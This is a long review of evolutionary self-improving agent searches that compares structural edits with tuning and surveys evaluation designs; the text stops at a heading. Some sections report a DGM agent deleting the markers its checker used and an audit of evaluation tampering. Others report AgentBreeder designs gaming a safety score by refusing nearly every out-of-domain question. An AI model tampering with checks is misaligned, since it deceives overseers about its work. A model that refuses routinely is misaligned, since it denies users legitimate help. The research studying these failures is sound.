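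The extra mechanisms in the evolutionary framework ShinkaEvolve had no clear overall benefit over two simpler baselines. With $20 per mathematical problem, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. A version of sampling that builds on earlier programs won four, tied two and lost three. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten contest problems. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per mathematical problem, so individual results on those problems are weak evidence.

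Gideoni and colleagues also used the methods to design agents for maths-competition questions. A ShinkaEvolve agent had a 49% chance of outscoring one from random sampling. On the test questions, agents from both methods did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

These results are evidence against elaborate selection rules, not against structural change. Sampling hundreds of programs that a language model writes from scratch also explores many structures. The model may therefore be able to write, in a single attempt, much of what a search appears to discover. Apparent discoveries may also depend on knowledge in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve found its best known solution in all three runs with expert hints about packing circles, but in only one of three without them.

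In machine-learning competitions, building on earlier programs did help. Independent sampling matched or beat Weco's AIDE on only two of ten tasks, while the baseline that showed the model earlier programs matched or beat it on six.

### What counts as a setting?

A structure has a definite tuning ceiling only once someone has listed its settings and their ranges. The 14 settings in Ferreira and colleagues' study include the network's number of layers and the pattern of its attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. Many researchers would call both architecture. An automatic rule picked out constants with capitalised names defined outside any function, and the script happened to define these two that way, so they counted as settings. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the same autoresearch task under the name "Architecture Design".

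A developer can turn any structural change into a setting by writing both versions into the program and adding a switch. Changing an ordinary number can also change the structure. For example, setting the retry cap in DGM's best agent to zero would remove retries.

EvoReplay's rules for what counts as a tunable setting exclude on/off switches, numbers that appear more than once in the code, and anything beyond eight settings per program. Different rules would produce different ceilings for the same code. Structural edits also create new settings to tune during a search. In the mathematical runs, the typical best program ended with 1.7 times as many numbers in its code as the starting program.

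One of Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical problems shows how much can depend on this choice. The task is to lower a bound by adjusting the coefficients of a function built from four terms. ShinkaEvolve, AlphaEvolve and both baselines all stopped at 0.3521, down from 0.3523 before these searches. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, and every method they reran reached 0.3482.

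That improvement was about 20 times larger than the gain from searching within the old formulation. Because people made the change by hand, it looks like new structure that the searches had missed. If the original program had offered the number of terms as a setting, along with the rescaling, the same improvement would have counted as tuning.

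## Can structural changes escape plateaus that tuning cannot?

Once tuning has brought a structure to its ceiling, raising the score further takes either a structural change or a better model. A structural change helps only if a structure with a higher ceiling exists and the search can reach it. The frozen model may be the limit, in which case all structures have about the same ceiling. If a better structure does exist, the model that writes the edits has to produce it, either in one edit or through intermediate designs. The search then has to keep that structure long enough to tune it, because its first version may score lower than the design it should replace.

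Experiments on agents have tested parts of this argument. DGM, AIDE² and the Huxley-Gödel Machine did not first tune an agent until it stopped improving, so their gains can't show that more tuning would have failed.

### A better structure that scores worse at first

Suppose thorough tuning has brought an agent to 58% of tasks solved, the most its structure allows. A structural edit then adds a memory for notes. With good settings the new structure could reach 66%, but its first version solves only 52% because it saves too many notes, which distract the model. Each later edit to its settings has a one-in-four chance of adding 3 points. The memory agent needs three successful edits to overtake the old agent, which takes 12 children on average.

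A search that accepts only children that beat the best score would usually discard the memory agent immediately. If each agent is scored on 60 independent tasks, noise would put the memory agent ahead of the old agent about 25% of the time. But the search selected the old agent for its high score, so the recorded score is probably inflated. If that score is 62%, the memory agent's chance of beating it falls to about 6%.

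DGM's formula for choosing parents gives the memory agent a better chance. If neither agent has children, the memory agent's weight is about 80% of the old agent's. Once the old agent has four working children and the memory agent still has none, DGM is about four times as likely to choose the memory agent as the old one.

However, a search can't afford to protect every new structure. At DGM's price of about $350 per child for 60 tasks, 12 children cost about $4,200. If only one in ten low-scoring new structures has a higher ceiling, giving each of them 12 children takes 120 children per success on average, more than the 80 in DGM's entire run.

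Language models may make the initial drop smaller because they can add a component, choose sensible settings for it and adapt the surrounding code in a single edit, which random mutation almost never does. If evaluations take little compute, a search can also tune each structure before comparing it with others, as Gallego's nested search does.

### How older methods protect new structures

Researchers who evolved neural networks faced the same problem. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, starts with minimal networks and lets mutations add neurons and connections. A new connection often lowers the score until evolution has adjusted its weight. NEAT therefore sorts networks into species, using this measure of the distance between two networks:

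δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E counts the genes in one network that are newer than any in the other, and D counts the remaining genes that only one of the two networks has. N is the number of genes in the larger network, and W is the average difference between the weights of shared connections. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the importance of each term. Networks within a threshold distance belong to the same species.

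NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, so each species produces offspring in proportion to its average fitness, regardless of its size. Suppose a population contains nine copies of the 58% agent and one 52% memory agent. If each agent produced offspring in proportion to its own fitness, the memory agent would produce about 9% of the next generation. As a separate species, it would produce 52/(52 + 58), or about 47%.

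Stanley and Miikkulainen tested this protection on the task of balancing two poles on a moving cart. Full NEAT succeeded in every run, after about 3,600 evaluations on average. Without dividing networks into species, it failed in 25% of runs and needed about seven times as many evaluations. With a fixed structure, it failed in 80% of runs. That failure rate is direct evidence that changing the structure helped, although a different fixed structure might have done better.

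NEAT numbers each new gene when it first appears, so it can match the genes that two networks share. Agent code has no such numbers, so *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge which steps are equivalent across agent workflows for planning and scheduling problems. The system merges equivalent steps into one graph, adds newly discovered steps and removes only those that remain weak, so one bad score doesn't necessarily eliminate a step. Huang and colleagues report that the graph contributed to the system's results.

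Novelty search, by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores the score during the search. They designed it for deceptive problems, where following the score leads away from the solution. In their example of a robot in a maze, if the score measures how close the robot ends up to the exit, selection favours robots that drive into a dead end near the exit. Novelty search instead rewards robots for ending up far from where earlier robots did. In a hard maze, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while selection by distance to the exit succeeded in three.

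Programs can differ in endless useless ways, whereas a maze has a limited number of places to explore. Novelty search for agents would therefore need a measure of behaviour that ignores most of these differences. DGM has no such measure, and the term that Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus in its parent-selection formula depends only on how many working children an agent has.

Archives balance score and novelty. MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, sorts designs into cells by chosen features and keeps the best design in each cell. For agents, the features might be cost per task and number of tools. An expensive agent with a new memory design would compete only with agents that have a similar cost and number of tools. DGM keeps every working child, so its agents compete for the chance to become parents but not for a place in the archive.

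### What did DGM's archive contribute?

Zhang and colleagues compared DGM with three altered versions:

| Version | Which agent it modifies | What makes the change | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any in the archive, by weighted chance | The agent itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best so far | The agent itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement | Any in the archive, by weighted chance | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
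| No archive | The latest working agent | The agent itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting agents scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot, so the version without an archive made almost no progress. But that version is a weak baseline, because it builds on the latest working agent even if that agent is worse than its parent, and it can never return to an earlier one. The greedy version is a fairer test of whether lower-scoring parents are useful. Full DGM beat the greedy version by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, compared with 27 and 24 over the version without an archive.

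The version without self-improvement made early gains and then levelled off. In that version the starting agent wrote every change, so better coding ability never fed back into the search.

Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, which they ran three times. The greedy version's 30.0% on Polyglot is far below the full system's average, but three runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary. On SWE-bench, with 200 independent tasks per agent, a 10-point difference is about two standard errors, before accounting for variation between runs.

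Full DGM also cost more, at about $22,000 for a SWE-bench run, compared with about $10,000 each for the versions without self-improvement and without the archive. This is probably partly because 51.3% of full DGM's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two versions, and working children go on to more tests. With another $12,000 of search, the cheaper versions might have closed some of the gap.

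The comparison of the four versions shows that the choice of parent and of the modifying agent matters. It doesn't test structural change against tuning, because all four versions could edit any part of the agent's code. To test that, Zhang and colleagues would have had to run a version of DGM that could change only settings.

The two dips in the best agent's lineage are more relevant to the argument about reachability. Both times, the lower-scoring child's descendants later outscored all their predecessors. A search that accepted only improvements would have ended this lineage at the first dip.

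The dips may not have been real losses of ability, because noise alone can move a score on 60 tasks by 6 points or more. An archive helps whether or not the dips were real, since it also keeps good agents that scored low by chance. But one successful lineage can't show how often low-scoring agents lead to improvements worth the money spent on them.

AIDE² shows that a search can keep improving without drawing parents from an archive. Its outer search always edits the best agent so far, and it still accepted seven rewrites. However, the agent that writes the changes sees earlier agents and their grades, so it can reuse ideas from rejected rewrites. It also runs on a much newer model than DGM did, and that model may need fewer intermediate steps.

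### Changes that only help together

*Beneath the Surface* contains a possible example of two changes that lower the score separately but raise it together. Wang and colleagues took components from eight evolved agents and added each on its own to the starting agents. With the Codex harness on Terminal-Bench, the starting agent succeeded in 69.9% of attempts. One component from the Hyperagents run lowered this to 69.1% and another lowered it to 68.0%, but the complete evolved agent reached 72.6%.

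A search that tested these components one at a time and accepted only improvements would have rejected both. But the differences are small. The 2.7-point gain is less than two standard errors, judging by the variation across the eight benchmark passes, and the two losses could easily be noise. In six of the eight cases, the complete agent was more reliable than the starting agent with either component alone.

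In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested whether stricter acceptance rules discard good designs by replaying different rules on 16 stored pools of candidates. The original rules kept the best candidate in 15 pools. A stricter rule, which required a higher average success rate and allowed only small losses on individual tasks, kept it in six.

The original rules had an advantage because they kept more candidates. After an adjustment for the number kept, the stricter rule did worse than the original rules with the MiniSWE harness and better with Codex. In the Codex pools where it did better, the starting agent was the best candidate and the only one the stricter rule kept. Strict acceptance therefore helps when most changes are harmful and hurts when a good change doesn't clearly beat the current design.

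### Forking the best solution in AIDE²

The outer search gave the final AIDE² agent its own way of escaping plateaus. The starting agent always tried to improve its highest-scoring solution. On an ALE-Bench task that Srikanth and colleagues examined, nearly all its solutions descended from a single draft.

The final agent uses five strategies, labelled conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist and robust simple. In 70% of ordinary steps, it chooses one using a formula that favours good past results but gives rarely used strategies a bonus. In the other 30%, it chooses at random, with better odds for strategies that have produced high scores. It then builds on the best solution labelled with the chosen strategy.

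Every five steps, the agent also forks its best solution, keeping the original and making a new version of it with a different strategy. For example, it might aggressively rewrite a conservative solution. If the fork fails, the original is still available. Because forks follow a fixed schedule, the agent doesn't need to detect a plateau first.

Srikanth and colleagues did not isolate the effect of forking, and they say it is unclear which components drive the agent's performance. Shorter prompts are a plausible alternative explanation. The final agent's prompts were typically about one-seventh as long as the starting agent's on one benchmark and about one-fiftieth as long on two others. Shorter prompts allowed more steps in runs limited by cost.

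FML-Bench limited runs by steps instead, and the final agent still outscored the starting agent. But long prompts can harm an agent even under a step limit. In five of the starting agent's 54 runs there, errors related to the model's input limit ended the search early. Running the final agent with and without forking would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Scoring whole branches

An agent's score only weakly predicts its best descendant's result, so Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates each parent's value by the pooled pass rate of its clade (the agent and all its descendants).

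Suppose one agent solved 35 of 60 tasks (58%), and its five children together solved 150 of 300. Another agent solved 31 of 60 (52%), but its two children solved 34 and 37. The first clade's pass rate is 185/360, or 51%, and the second's is 102/180, or 57%. The estimate therefore favours the second agent even though its own score is lower.

A new structure has no descendants yet, so its estimate depends only on its own score. It can still be selected because the selection rule is partly random. For each agent, the search draws a plausible pass rate from a probability distribution based on the passes and failures of the agent's clade (the agent and its descendants), then modifies the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, which makes the search greedier.

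The Huxley-Gödel Machine also runs fewer tests per agent, on average, than DGM. It runs one task at a time and creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents, with an average of fewer than 15 tests each. DGM ran 60 tests on every working child in its main SWE-bench run.

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine beat DGM by two tasks. On Polyglot, it rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, compared with 27.1% for DGM and 25.4% for SICA. These percentages fit a set of 59 tasks, which would make its lead over DGM two tasks again. The systems differ in how they choose parents, allocate tests and pick the final agent, so the results can't show how much the clade estimate contributed.

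The correlations are better evidence for the estimate, but they depend on how agents are weighted. The figures given earlier give more weight to agents with more test results. When all agents count equally, the clade estimate's correlation with the best descendant's result on SWE-bench is only 0.512, compared with 0.406 for DGM's measure. On Polyglot, the clade estimate's advantage is large with either weighting.

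Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true value of each clade could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes, among other things, that finding proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent matters. It defines a clade's true value as the expected result of the best agent the clade will produce, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate averages over the agents the clade has already produced. A clade with one brilliant agent and nine poor ones can therefore score lower than a clade of ten mediocre agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing high scorers more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

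In a larger run with 8,000 tests, the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the evolved agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%.

### Do searches pick the parents that improve most?

*Beneath the Surface* tested parent selection more directly. For each combination of benchmark and harness, Wang and colleagues pooled the four methods' final agents and generated three children from each by the same procedure. They defined the best parent as the one whose children improved on its test-task performance the most on average. They calculated how often the selection rules of Hyperagents, A-Evolve and GEPA would have picked that parent.

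| Benchmark | Harness | Chance of picking the best parent |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | MiniSWE | 17.5% |
| τ³-Banking | Codex | 8.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniSWE | 59.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex | 55.7% |

The rules were right 35% of the time on average over the four pools, a modest advantage over the 25% expected from random choice. They did worse than chance on the banking tasks and much better than chance on Terminal-Bench.

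The highest-scoring agent was not the best parent in any pool. This is only weak evidence against choosing parents by score, because it would happen 32% of the time if the best parent were random. The definition of the best parent also disadvantages high scorers. If luck inflated an agent's test score, its children will appear to gain less, and a strong agent has less room to improve.

A search usually needs the best child, which may not come from the parent whose children improve the most. A parent that scores 60% and whose children gain 1 point produces better agents than a parent that scores 50% and whose children gain 5 points. The second parent's lineage could overtake the first over many generations, but a one-generation test can't show whether it would.

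### Can better prompts do the same job?

Two studies compared prompt changes with structural changes. *Maestro* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2025) describes a commercial system that alternates between the two. In one step, it keeps the agent's graph of modules and connections fixed and tunes the prompts, models and other settings. In the other, it tries small edits to the graph. Each new graph inherits the old settings and is tuned briefly before the comparison, which reduces the risk of rejecting a good structure because of bad settings. The company, RELAI, keeps the technical details secret.

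| Task | Start | Settings only | Settings and structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | – | 70.3% | 72.3% |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | – | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Completing a financial interview | 2% | 66% | 92% |

On HotpotQA, the structural change led to correct answers on only six more of the 300 questions. The new graph had a separate step for extracting the names of people and things from the text. But the optimised prompt already told the model to identify the names in the question, so the new step may have added little.

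The interview agent had to cover five topics, and it kept skipping questions. Maestro added a variable that records which topics are complete and shows the model this list on every turn. Complete interviews rose from 33 to 46 out of 50, an improvement too large to be luck if the interviews are independent. However, the agent interviewed only ten simulated customers, five times each, and a language model judged the results. A prompt telling the agent to repeat its own list of completed topics might have achieved some of the same gain.

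In a fourth experiment, Maestro gave a financial question-answering agent tools for calculating averages, standard deviations and growth rates. Tuning alone raised its score by about 20 points, and tuning with structural changes raised it by about 41. The starting agent had to do these calculations in the model's text, and better instructions don't make a model's arithmetic reliable.

*Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2025) makes the strongest case for optimising prompts. On maths problems, optimising one agent's prompt improved accuracy more than using the same number of tokens on additional agents with default prompts. Most arrangements of several agents didn't help much even after prompt optimisation. On HotpotQA, debate between agents improved results by 3 points, while the other arrangements had no effect or made results worse.

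Their system, MASS, therefore optimises prompts first. It improves the prompts within each small arrangement of agents, then searches for the best combination of arrangements, and finally optimises all the prompts together. On eight benchmarks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the three stages added about 6, 3 and 2 points to the score of a single agent with an optimised prompt.

It would be a mistake to credit the first 6 points to prompts alone, because that stage also replaces the single agent with the best small arrangement. The averages that Zhou and colleagues report allow a rough separation:

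| Prompts | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 65.3% | 70.3% (debate) |
| Optimised | About 68% | 78.8% (MASS) |

Optimising one agent's prompt gained roughly 2.5 points, and adding a debate with default prompts gained 5. Doing both and searching over arrangements gained 13.5. So prompts and structure seem to reinforce each other, and a search that changes only one of them may miss most of the gain. But the single agent used fewer tokens, so these comparisons don't show which option is better for the same number of tokens.

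Access to the harness's source code may also matter less than expected. In *Beneath the Surface*, AHE and Hyperagents improved reliability by an average of 4.2 points with MiniSWE, whose source code they could edit, and 4.3 points with Codex, where they could change only the outer layers. But those layers include skills and external control steps as well as prompts, so this result doesn't show that changing prompts alone is enough.

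Prompts are probably enough when the model already has the needed ability and only lacks instructions, but they are not enough when the agent lacks a tool or can't obtain the information it needs. MASS provides little evidence about the second case because most of its structural options are ways for copies of one model to vote, criticise or debate. Its main experiments also used Gemini 1.5 models, and newer models may follow long written procedures better, which would let prompts replace more structure.

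### Does more freedom to edit make cheating easier?

Structural search usually requires permission to edit code, and those edits can break the agent. Nearly half of DGM's child agents lost the basic ability to edit code, whereas a bad prompt rarely stops an agent from running. Code edits can also change the information the evaluator receives, as when a DGM agent removed the markers that its checker relied on.

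Limiting the search to prompts would have prevented that edit, but not every way of fooling the checker. A prompt telling the model never to write those markers itself could have raised the score while the model kept faking tool calls in another format.

The tampering audit gives mixed evidence on whether wider editing freedom leads to more tampering. AFlow, which edits only workflows, had far fewer flagged iterations than DGM or Hyperagents, but ADAS had the most, even though its meta-agent can't modify itself. The systems also differ in how much code they change per iteration. A controlled test would run the same search with narrow and wide editing permissions, keep the model and tasks the same, and count the changes that affect the evaluation.

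## Which evaluation designs keep the search closer to its goal?

Every evaluation design that researchers have tried protects against only some of the ways a score can diverge from the goal. For example, an agent can still score well by luck on hidden tests, and a statistical test that rules out luck will still accept an agent that fools the checker.

| Design | Failure it targets | Failure it leaves | Main extra cost |
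|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden scoring | Edits written to fit visible tests | Luck, flaws in the hidden check | Tasks set aside |
| Statistical acceptance | Luck | Flaws in the check | Many more test runs |
| Changing evaluators | Exploits of one fixed judge | Errors in the ground truth | Labelled examples, rescoring |
| Separate objectives | One goal traded away for another | Flaws in each score | A test for each goal |
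| Counting lost tasks and cost | Losses hidden behind a better average | Fit to the validation tasks | Little |
| No task scores | Luck and exploits favoured by selection | Harmful edits that nobody measures | None during the search |

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permissions outside the code that agents can edit, a precaution that applies to all of these evaluation designs.

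### Why a hidden score can still mislead

If the model that edits the designs never sees certain tasks or their results, it can't tailor its edits to them. But the search still uses those results to choose designs, which is enough to inflate the winner's score.

Iacob and colleagues divided the 113 tasks of DeepSWE into three groups. The model that writes changes may request results on 28 training tasks. Results on 57 validation tasks determine which designs the search builds on, and the model never sees them. The other 28 tasks are not used until the search ends.

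If 80 agents all had a true pass rate of 75%, the luckiest would still score about 89% on the 57 validation tasks. This would happen even if the model that writes the changes never saw the results.

Selection can also make an agent gradually better at the hidden tasks in particular, for example by keeping edits that help with databases if many validation tasks involve them. Both effects can influence AIDE²'s hidden grade and the regression tests in *Self-Harness*, because these determine which edits are kept.

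To get an unbiased score for the winning design, developers therefore need tasks that have not influenced any decision, and they can use those tasks only once. If they adjust the search after a disappointing result and test again on the same tasks, those tasks become another validation set. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* calls for a continuous supply of new tasks, partly because fixed benchmarks leak into the archives of evolutionary searches.

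Setting tasks aside also leaves fewer for each purpose. With 28 test tasks and a pass rate of 75%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

### Accepting a change only on fresh evidence

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. The search may use any data to find a promising change. It then freezes the changed design, compares it with the current one on fresh data, and adopts the change only if the evidence passes a threshold set in advance.

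The threshold gets stricter with every attempt. If δ is the acceptable risk of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement, attempt number k may use at most

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

of that risk. With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the search runs. The guarantee holds only if the goal being measured stays the same, the confirmation data are valid and no design can alter the evaluator.

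Wu and colleagues tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on a simple numerical problem where they knew the true value of every setting. A search that accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false acceptances and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

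A simpler rule that used fresh data with a constant 5% threshold also made no false acceptances and needed fewer evaluations than the full method. In this experiment, the benefit came from the fresh data, not the shrinking threshold. When Wu and colleagues required more numerical precision, even the search without confirmation made no errors, so the extra evaluations provided no benefit.

They also ran two rounds on an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the development data and 11.9 points in 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system adopted it. The second raised accuracy by 0.428 points on the development data, but measured accuracy fell by 0.016 points in the fresh comparisons. A search that used only the development score would have counted the second change as an improvement.

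Those 25,000 comparisons took about half a minute because classifying an image takes little compute, but comparing agents is far more expensive. The first attempt would need about 470 fresh tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming the 5-point gain in the earlier example of shared tasks. The tenth would need about 1,000, twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. At DGM's prices, running both designs on 1,000 tasks would cost nearly $12,000.

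A strict threshold without enough data mostly blocks progress. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, with at most 512 observations per attempt, a modest real improvement had a 29% chance of being accepted at a constant 5% threshold, but only a 5% chance at the stricter threshold for the tenth attempt. A search run this way could plateau because its test can't confirm good changes. Wu and colleagues credit a later analysis, Safe Harness, with distinguishing this problem from a failure to generate good changes.

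Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold can fix a bad objective. The DGM agent that removed the markers from its log did score higher on the check, so more data would only have confirmed the gain.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators along with its agents, for example a paper reviewer along with a paper writer. The search works as follows:

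1. It freezes one evaluator and uses it to grade every agent until the next checkpoint. The period between two checkpoints is an epoch.
2. During the epoch, it also evolves rival evaluators and tests them on ground truth, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, these are real papers and the decisions on them.
3. At the checkpoint, the rival with the best lower confidence bound on the ground truth replaces the current evaluator. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
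4. After a replacement, the search erases every score that the old evaluator influenced. It keeps other scores, such as results from running code, and regrades old designs only when it returns to them.

The lower bound is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the evaluator's numbers of right and wrong answers. It favours evaluators that have been tested on more cases. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 papers gets a bound of about 64%, while one that is right on 45 of 50 gets about 80%.

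Checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... evaluations, so chances to replace the evaluator become rarer as the search continues. This schedule limits regrading to about twice the number of evaluations, even if the evaluator changes at every checkpoint and the search regrades everything.

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search whose evaluators never changed. The table shows the best specialist agents from each:

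| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| DeepSWE | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Paper writing | Mean acceptance by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing | Mean grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Proof writing | Proofs with full marks | 45.0% | 48.3% |

### Did better evaluators produce better agents?

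On Polyglot, the main benefit was that the search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) to find its best agents. The pass rate differed by only three tasks out of 166.

Shared code is a more plausible explanation for the DeepSWE difference, which is two tasks out of 28, than better reviewing. Of the accepted code edits, 83% changed parts that the coder and reviewer both used or changed both roles. Better reviewing by the evaluator, a code reviewer, probably doesn't explain the difference, because every reviewer before the last one approved at least 82% of the patches that failed the tests, and the search had already generated its best coding agent before the last reviewer took over.

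The paper-writing result is larger. Finding the writer with 40.5% acceptance took about five times as many tokens as finding the baseline writer, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8% with nearly the same number of tokens as the baseline. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as these writers. Excluding that reviewer, mean acceptance still rises from about 26% to 44%. But no human judged the papers, and the reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's work ranged from 5% to 86%.

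A related experiment shows why a fixed judge is risky. When Iacob and colleagues kept the reviewer fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although only half of the human-written papers in the ground truth were accepted. By then the reviewer could no longer tell the writer's papers apart.

In proof writing, the evolved prover had a higher mean grade than both the fixed-evaluator prover and IMO25, a human-designed system that averaged 4.07. But IMO25 earned full marks on 55.0% of its proofs, more than either of the other two provers. The standard errors are about 0.4 points for the mean grades and 6 percentage points for the full-mark rates, so most of these differences could be noise.

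The prover seems to have partly adapted to the grader from its own search. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 of IMO25's proofs. Without the prover's own grader, the prover's mean grade was 4.03, slightly below IMO25's 4.08.

The ground truth also limits what replacing evaluators can correct. If conference decisions favour polished writing over sound experiments, a reviewer that learns this bias will match the decisions better, so the replacement rule will promote it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that weak or biased ground truth can let evaluators drift, and that even good ground truth limits them to the judgements it contains.

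In a further experiment, new reviewers were rewarded for rejecting the AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, about 30%, but its accuracy on the ground truth was 80%, compared with 84% for the best earlier reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are desirable only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody measured. The reward also counts a rejection as correct even if the paper deserved acceptance.

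### Keeping security as a separate objective

A single score that combines several goals lets a search trade one for another. Harmony Harness, by Yu and colleagues, avoids this by keeping several harnesses at once, each for a different balance between working code and secure code. It judges a harness by its largest weighted shortfall:

g = max over objectives j of λⱼ × (best score seen on j − this harness's score on j)

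The weights λ describe the desired balance, and lower values of g are better. Suppose the best scores so far are 80% for function and 90% for security. One harness scores 80% and 60%, and another scores 70% and 68%. The first has the higher average, but with equal weights the second wins under this rule because its largest shortfall is 22 points, compared with 30 for the first. A new harness can replace at most two existing ones with similar weights, so one strong design can't take over the collection.

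Harmony Harness's security gains carried over to new tasks better than those of DGM, which uses a single combined score. On SecRepoBench, Harmony Harness raised the security pass rate by 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 points on held-out tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. DGM kept none of its gain on the held-out tasks. On BaxBench, another secure-coding benchmark, Harmony Harness gained 21.4 points on the search tasks and 10.7 on the held-out tasks, while DGM gained 10.7 and 3.6.

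The separate objective accounts for only part of the improvement. Harmony Harness also stores general components separately from benchmark-specific ones and assembles a harness for each task. Together, these two features raised the share of search tasks with working, secure code from 63.3% to 76.7%. With both features in place, using a weighted average of the two objectives instead of the shortfall rule gave 70.0%, so the rule itself added about 7 points, or two of 30 tasks.

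The held-out sets have only about 30 tasks each, but Yu and colleagues also took the harness evolved on BaxBench and tested it on CWEval, a benchmark with 357 tasks in a different format. The security score rose by 15.5 points, while the score for working code fell by 2.0. This is their best evidence that the harness's security gains generalize beyond BaxBench.

### A second objective can also be gamed

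*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) searches for arrangements of cooperating models that are both capable and safe. The search groups similar designs and draws parents from each group's Pareto front, the designs that no other design in the group beats on one objective without losing on the other. A language model scores safety by judging the answers to 100 harmful or manipulative prompts.

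The reported safety improvement over the safest starting design, which scored 40.8%, averaged 79.4% across three runs, with capability maintained or improved. The selected designs scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, so two runs more than doubled the starting score and the third raised it modestly.

The capability claim is harder to accept for one run. Its selected design scored 62.0 on a reading-comprehension benchmark, just above the weakest starting design (61.4) and 16 points below the best (78.0).

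The safety score was also easy to game. Rosser and Foerster found that designs could raise it by refusing almost any question outside their usual domain. One design scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on a separate helpfulness test, where every starting design scored at least 85%. The researchers used the helpfulness test to exclude such designs from the results.

When Rosser and Foerster rewarded unsafe answers along with capability, the search found a design that gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time but scored about as well on reading comprehension as the starting designs. A capability score alone would not have revealed the safety problem. A separate safety measurement is therefore useful, but each new objective is another proxy that needs its own check.

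### Counting lost tasks and cost

The final agents in *Beneath the Surface* all lost some tasks that their starting agents could solve, and most of the more reliable ones cost more per attempt. Wang and colleagues responded with Audit-Guided Evolution, which makes four revisions to A-Evolve:

- **Choosing a parent.** The search still picks the agent with the highest validation score. If several are tied, it prefers the one that does worse than the starting agent on the fewest tasks.
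- **Diagnosis.** A model judges the agent's behaviour from its tool calls and their results, without seeing the benchmark's scores or hidden tests.
- **Writing the change.** The model must name the observed problem, its likely cause and the expected trade-off, then make one coherent change that preserves useful behaviour.
- **Acceptance.** A child must beat its parent's validation score, or match it at a lower cost.

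Lost tasks and cost therefore matter only when scores are tied. Ties should be fairly common, because each agent attempts only 19 or 20 validation tasks, once each, so scores change in steps of about 5 points.

| Setting | Reliability, A-Evolve | Reliability, Audit-Guided Evolution | Tasks lost, A-Evolve | Tasks lost, Audit-Guided Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 26.3% | 34.0% | 6 | 2 |
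| Banking, Codex | 28.1% | 38.1% | 8 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 68.0% | 71.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 68.0% | 73.5% | 3 | 1 |

Reliability and coverage rose in all four settings, and the searches cost about the same as A-Evolve's. The finished agents were cheaper to run than A-Evolve's on Terminal-Bench but more expensive on the banking tasks.

A-Evolve was a weak baseline, since its agents were less reliable than the starting agent in three of the four settings. Audit-Guided Evolution beat the best of the other methods in each setting by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, with one run per setting. Wang and colleagues also introduced all four revisions together, so the gains may come from better diagnosis and editing instead of the new acceptance rule.

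### Searching without task scores

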